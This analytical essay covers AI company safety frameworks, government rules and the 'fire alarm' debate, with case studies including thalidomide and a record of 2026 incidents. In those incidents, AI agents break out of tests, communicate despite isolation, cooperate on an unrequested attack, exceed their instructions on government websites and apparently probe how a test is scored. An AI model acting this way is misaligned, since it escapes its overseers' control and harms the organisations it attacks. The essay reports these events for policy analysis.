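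But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the framework dated from 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. A document that old may well need revising, and OpenAI described the changes as stricter. Even so, thresholds are less reassuring when the company they bind can change them once its models reach them.

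On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, keeping the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The threshold changed the company's behaviour, leading to tighter security, restricted access and delayed work. But OpenAI defined the level, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough, so the threshold gave no one outside the company a say in when the danger was under control.

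A red line would have been stricter, because no safeguard makes it acceptable to release a model that crosses one. Schuett and colleagues list several red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024. One rules out any AI system that can, on its own, carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses, and a Critical model would probably cross it.

OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not classed any model before Astra as Critical, so a model can evidently do real damage below the level at which the framework calls for a halt.

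### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it adopted version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause even if no other company did. Under this version, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

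Anthropic's stated reason, which Anterola and colleagues quote, is that safety is "a collective action problem". The overall risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do. If one careful company stops while the others carry on, the most capable models will come from the less careful ones, and the world may be no safer.

The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. A pledge that applies only to a company with a clear lead will not bind anybody in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, which doesn't make it wrong but does give outsiders a reason to examine it closely.

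Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues point to a clause saying that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar exception, which lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. OpenAI's framework also allows for this marginal risk.

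Stelling and colleagues give Anthropic credit for explaining itself at length, but they found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. For example, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its commitments. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates".

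The revision also left Anthropic without a threshold for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues found that the previous version had named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but put off setting a threshold. Version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests whether its models can carry out cyberattacks, but it has not committed to adding safeguards in response to any result. That summer, it found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

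### What governments require

Governments have mostly told companies to set thresholds but let them choose where. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the point at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The promise was voluntary, and each company could define that point by the model's abilities, estimated risk or other factors.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic" risk. These include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Koessler and colleagues think the amount of computing is useful only as a first filter, because it is easy to measure early but a poor guide to danger.

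Developers can show that they comply with these duties by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework with criteria for which risks they will accept. They must also leave a safety margin in case a model improves after testing, the tests miss something or users get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave no such margin. The code lets a company rate a risk in words, such as "moderate", instead of stating a probability.

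California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million if they violate them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws require companies to reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, this definition specifies how bad a disaster must be but sets no limit on its probability.

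Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives those rules some force, but it also encourages companies to write vague ones. If a company says only that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, it is hard to show that it broke its rule. A company can also delete a promise so that it no longer has to keep it. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation in California.

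Common minimum thresholds would remove some of this incentive. Anterola and colleagues think a common minimum for cyberattacks is feasible at about the level of OpenAI's High threshold, because Google DeepMind's threshold describes roughly the same harm. This minimum would still need an outside body with the power to inspect and penalise companies. A common minimum isn't yet possible at OpenAI's Critical level, because neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent.

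## Events and warnings that prompt action

A triggering event is an incident or public warning after which people act on a danger they already knew about. Companies set thresholds so that they will act on a danger before it hurts anyone. Governments and voters more often act after something has gone wrong, even when experts described the danger years earlier.

A triggering event can prompt action partly by providing new evidence. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026, only months after the international review had judged AI systems unable to escape human control, even well-informed people learned something. Such an event also changes what people can comfortably say and do. In a quiet year, a senator who proposes an expensive safety law has to justify its urgency, but an accident shifts that burden to opponents who want to delay it.

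### The smoke-filled room

People may ignore a danger in plain sight because everyone around them looks calm. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested this on students who thought they had come to fill in a questionnaire. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, the experimenters let in white smoke through a vent a few minutes after the students started writing, and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

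Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors instructed to ignore it. In another version, three ordinary students sat together. If each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and decided independently, at least one would do so about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). But someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, although the smoke grew thick enough to make people cough.

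One explanation is that each student hid their worry for fear of looking silly, saw that the others looked calm, and concluded that nobody else was worried. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that people take others' calm as a sign that the smoke is harmless. Better evidence of a fire should help people who think the smoke is harmless, but it may not be enough for those who already suspect a fire and don't want to be the one who stands up.

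Eight groups is a small sample, and crowds are not always passive. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and this was most likely when the most people were present. A fight is harder to mistake for something harmless than smoke is. A crowd can also make help more likely overall while making each person less likely to help. If twenty bystanders each had an independent 11% chance of stepping in, at least one would do so about 90% of the time.

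### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people are reacting to advanced AI much as those students reacted to smoke. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, and he could not remember any alarm that had turned out to be a real fire. People leave the building anyway, because everyone can hear the alarm and knows that everyone else can, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argues that there will never be an equivalent alarm for AI.

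1. Many people say they will take the danger seriously once there is a clear sign that AGI is near.
2. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often can't tell how near it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one.
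3. Any sign short of AGI itself is open to argument, because an impressive result may only show that the task was easier than people thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about general intelligence.
4. There will therefore be no moment when everybody knows that everybody else agrees it is time to act, and anyone waiting for that moment will wait too long.

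He suggests a test for people who think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years but feel too uncertain to act. They imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do. If acting then feels easier, uncertainty about the date was not their real reason for waiting.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but thinks Yudkowsky misunderstands fire alarms. People often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Those who leave often do so because the noise is unbearable or because a university or employer will be angry if they stay.

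In her view, groups usually respond to danger gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another goes to look, and concern grows or fades as they compare notes. She thinks societies responded in much the same way to recombinant DNA and damage to the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were destroying ozone, and several countries then banned them. But a few scientists had been worried before that, and their concern had prompted the investigation.

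Grace also points out that somebody has to build a fire alarm. People write evacuation rules long before any fire, when caution doesn't make them look frightened, and others can later follow those rules without having to defend their own judgement. Safety thresholds for AI are meant to work the same way.

So far, each of them has been partly right. By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were publicly warning of disaster, so fear of AI had become respectable without any single decisive sign, as Grace would expect. But the signs are still open to argument. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has achieved several things people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, such as playing Go and creating art, without producing agreement that it is. It distinguishes a fire alarm, which would convince people that AGI is close, from a "warning shot", such as an AI system trying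 to break out of a laboratory. The break-ins of 2026 were warning shots that showed AI systems can already cause trouble, but people still disagree about what comes next.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for clearer evidence also has a drawback, which David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, buildings and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the early 1900s a British royal commission thought its worst effect was the dust it raised from untarred roads. When the larger problems became obvious, whole cities already depended on driving.

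Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, so he advised people to choose technologies and policies they can reverse, and to keep looking for signs that a choice has turned out badly. By that standard, a company does well to test its agents on a network with no outside connection, since it can add the connection later but can't undo a break-in. Replacing a hospital's staff with software is harder to reverse, because the people who knew how to do the work will have left.

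Collingridge's dilemma has exceptions. Governments removed lead from petrol after most of the world's cars had come to run on it, although this took decades. The dilemma is much worse for extinction than for Collingridge's examples, because conclusive evidence of the harm would come too late for anyone to act on it. A society that wants to act in time has to respond to smaller incidents or to disasters in other societies.

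### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Birth defects caused by thalidomide prompted the United States to act. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In November 1961, doctors linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the company withdrew it from the German market that month. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with such injuries, though estimates vary.

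Very few of the children harmed by thalidomide were American. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug since 1960 because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. But its American distributor had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials, and at least 17 affected children were born in the country.

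Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices. By June 1962 other senators had badly weakened his bill. On 15 July the Washington Post reported Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, and Americans saw pictures of European children harmed by the drug. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. The law required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it, and ended a rule that let a new drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time.

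Thalidomide probably caused the law to pass. The bill was failing when the news broke, it became law less than three months later, and no other event easily explains the change. But thalidomide does not explain much of the law's contents. The drug worked well as a sedative, so a rule requiring drugs to be effective would not have kept it out, and Kelsey had already blocked it under the existing 1938 law. Congress passed a version of the bill already before it, which Kefauver had begun for other reasons.

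Thalidomide is a single case, and the circumstances favoured action. Little depended on the drug, so it was easy to withdraw, and its link to the injuries was unmistakable. People also remember disasters that led to laws better than those that didn't, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often disasters lead to laws.

### July to December 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that it had been hacked. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

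At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work over the summer. In early September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

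Congress moved more slowly. In *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) counted three Senate proposals in mid-September, including a ban on superintelligence, and found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

News reports differ on what caused OpenAI's second pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that the pause came hours after a disclosure on 25 September about agents that had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites that summer. In one case, the agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet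 access.

The dates support the second account. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, so the 11-day pause must have begun around 20 September, five days before the disclosure about government websites. The disclosure may have affected when OpenAI told the public, or how much work it stopped, but it can't have caused the pause.

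The table lists the main actions of these months and leaves out proposals that nobody has adopted.

| Action | Date and length | Apparent trigger | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training | Two weeks, announced 18 August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and worries about its next model | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Break-ins by its own models | Anthropic, by its own choice |
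| Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators | From 12 September, no end date | Amodei's essay | Only the two companies, by promise |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| The US and China agreed to share information on AI dangers | Late September, no end date | A meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi | No company |
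| White House accord on auditing AI companies | 29 September, no end date | The break-ins and the executives' own warnings | Nobody; the six companies that signed can ignore it |
| Local votes against data centres | 3 November; terms vary | Electricity bills, water use and distrust of AI | Builders, where the measure was binding |
| US rule on Chinese firms renting advanced chips abroad | 16 November, interim | A spying scandal involving Nvidia, which makes the chips | Companies covered by US export law |

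Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress by early December on what a law should contain. The companies chose every pause themselves, and none lasted more than a few weeks.

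### Whether these were ordinary security failures

A good deal of evidence supports Yann LeCun's description of the break-ins as engineering failures. Anthropic had set up its tests wrongly, and a configuration error let OpenAI's research model reach the internet. One flaw found in OpenAI's later checks was in Brotli, a common data compression tool. Someone had corrected Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew that the bug was a security risk, but its developers had not released a new version. Human hackers exploit mistakes like these every day, and companies fix them without asking whether humanity is at risk.

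On this view, a program instructed to attack computers will attack ones it should not reach if it has a route to them, so the route should be closed. OpenAI closed it, then set teams of agents to try to get out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws they found, and that the agents had no easy way to reach the internet while evading its monitoring.

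This explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them cooperated on an attack nobody had asked for. The agents on government websites went beyond their instructions even though no barrier had failed. Some configuration errors are inevitable, so it matters a great deal whether the system behind the barrier searches for them.

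Future incidents should help show which of the two views is right. They should become rarer as companies repair their systems if the problem is ordinary security, but keep appearing by new routes if capable agents tend to look for ways around any restriction. OpenAI's second escape came about two months after the first, and after the company had tightened security, which is some evidence for the more worrying view. OpenAI expects to pause again. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but many of these cases came from a review of past activity, so the number doesn't show whether incidents are becoming more common.

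The two views also overlap, because an engineering failure can be a warning about a larger danger, as a small leak at a nuclear plant can be.

### Which triggers led to action

The evidence that a event prompted action is strongest for incidents. OpenAI's second pause began when a model escaped. The company spent the pause closing possible escape routes and resumed training once the repairs were done. The timing, the repairs and the company's explanation all point to the escape as the cause. The cause of OpenAI's first pause is less clear because, in the same weeks, the company was also worried that Astra had reached the Critical level. Both the break-in and the threshold called for tighter security, and nothing public shows how much each contributed.

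An advantage of a threshold is that people can be told in advance what to do when it is crossed, whereas an incident such as a break-in only shows that something is wrong. But OpenAI could rewrite its own rule for how to respond, which people who hear a fire alarm usually can't do.

The effect of insiders' warnings is less clear. Amodei's essay appeared within about a week of Coxon's resignation, but he might well have written it anyway. Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth break-in, and Amodei had already signed the AI employees' letter in July. A draft of the essay dated August would show that the resignation did not prompt it.

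The essay is more likely to have influenced the White House accord, which came 17 days later. Amodei and Altman signed the accord, which relies on auditors, including some from outside the companies, similar to the outside evaluators Amodei had proposed. But Amodei called for a slower pace in his title, and the president who signed the accord had said days earlier that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes". If the warnings did lead to the accord, it includes few of their recommendations.

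Public opinion can't explain why the companies paused in the summer of 2026 and not before, because it had hardly changed. As early as 2023, far more Americans thought AI was developing too fast than too slowly, and no company paused then. Public concern may still have made the pauses easier to announce.

Voters did act directly on data centres. Mills reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules. The institute generally opposes regulation, but these points are fair,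 and they limit what the votes can show about the country as a whole.

Whether AI helped the Democrats win both houses of Congress is disputed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Brent Buchanan, who runs a Republican polling firm, said at the event Mills covered that AI ranked last among the things driving people's votes, at 1%. Both figures can be right if voters were asked whether AI mattered in the first case and what mattered most in the second. Polls on AI more generally show the same gap between concern and salience.

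Voters who oppose data centres do not necessarily choose candidates for that reason. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having one in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans. Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that any general panic about AI would focus on "relatively trivial dangers". Electricity bills matter to the people who pay them, but limiting where a company builds data centres will do little to keep its AI agents from escaping a test.

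The one federal rule in the table that binds companies came from a different fear. In late October the New York Times reported that US officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed already faced claims that it had helped to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule, which followed on 16 November and dealt with Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in data centres outside China.

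The rule closely fits the scandal in subject and timing, but 18 days is a short time to write an export rule, so officials may have started earlier. Its purpose was to keep computing power from a rival, and it would have been just as useful to someone who did not fear AI.

Congress already has several drafts of AI legislation, as it had drafts of drug legislation when the thalidomide story broke. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026) reports that House Republicans hope to pass a bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The bill would set up a centre to develop and test safety rules, with $100 million a year for three years. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote it, has also worked with the Democrat Lori Trahan on the FRONTIER Act. She is rewriting that act to require more incident reporting, and audits when AI systems help build new ones, but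 he has not yet agreed to the changes. If a serious accident forced Congress to act within weeks, the strength of the law could depend on which draft was ready.
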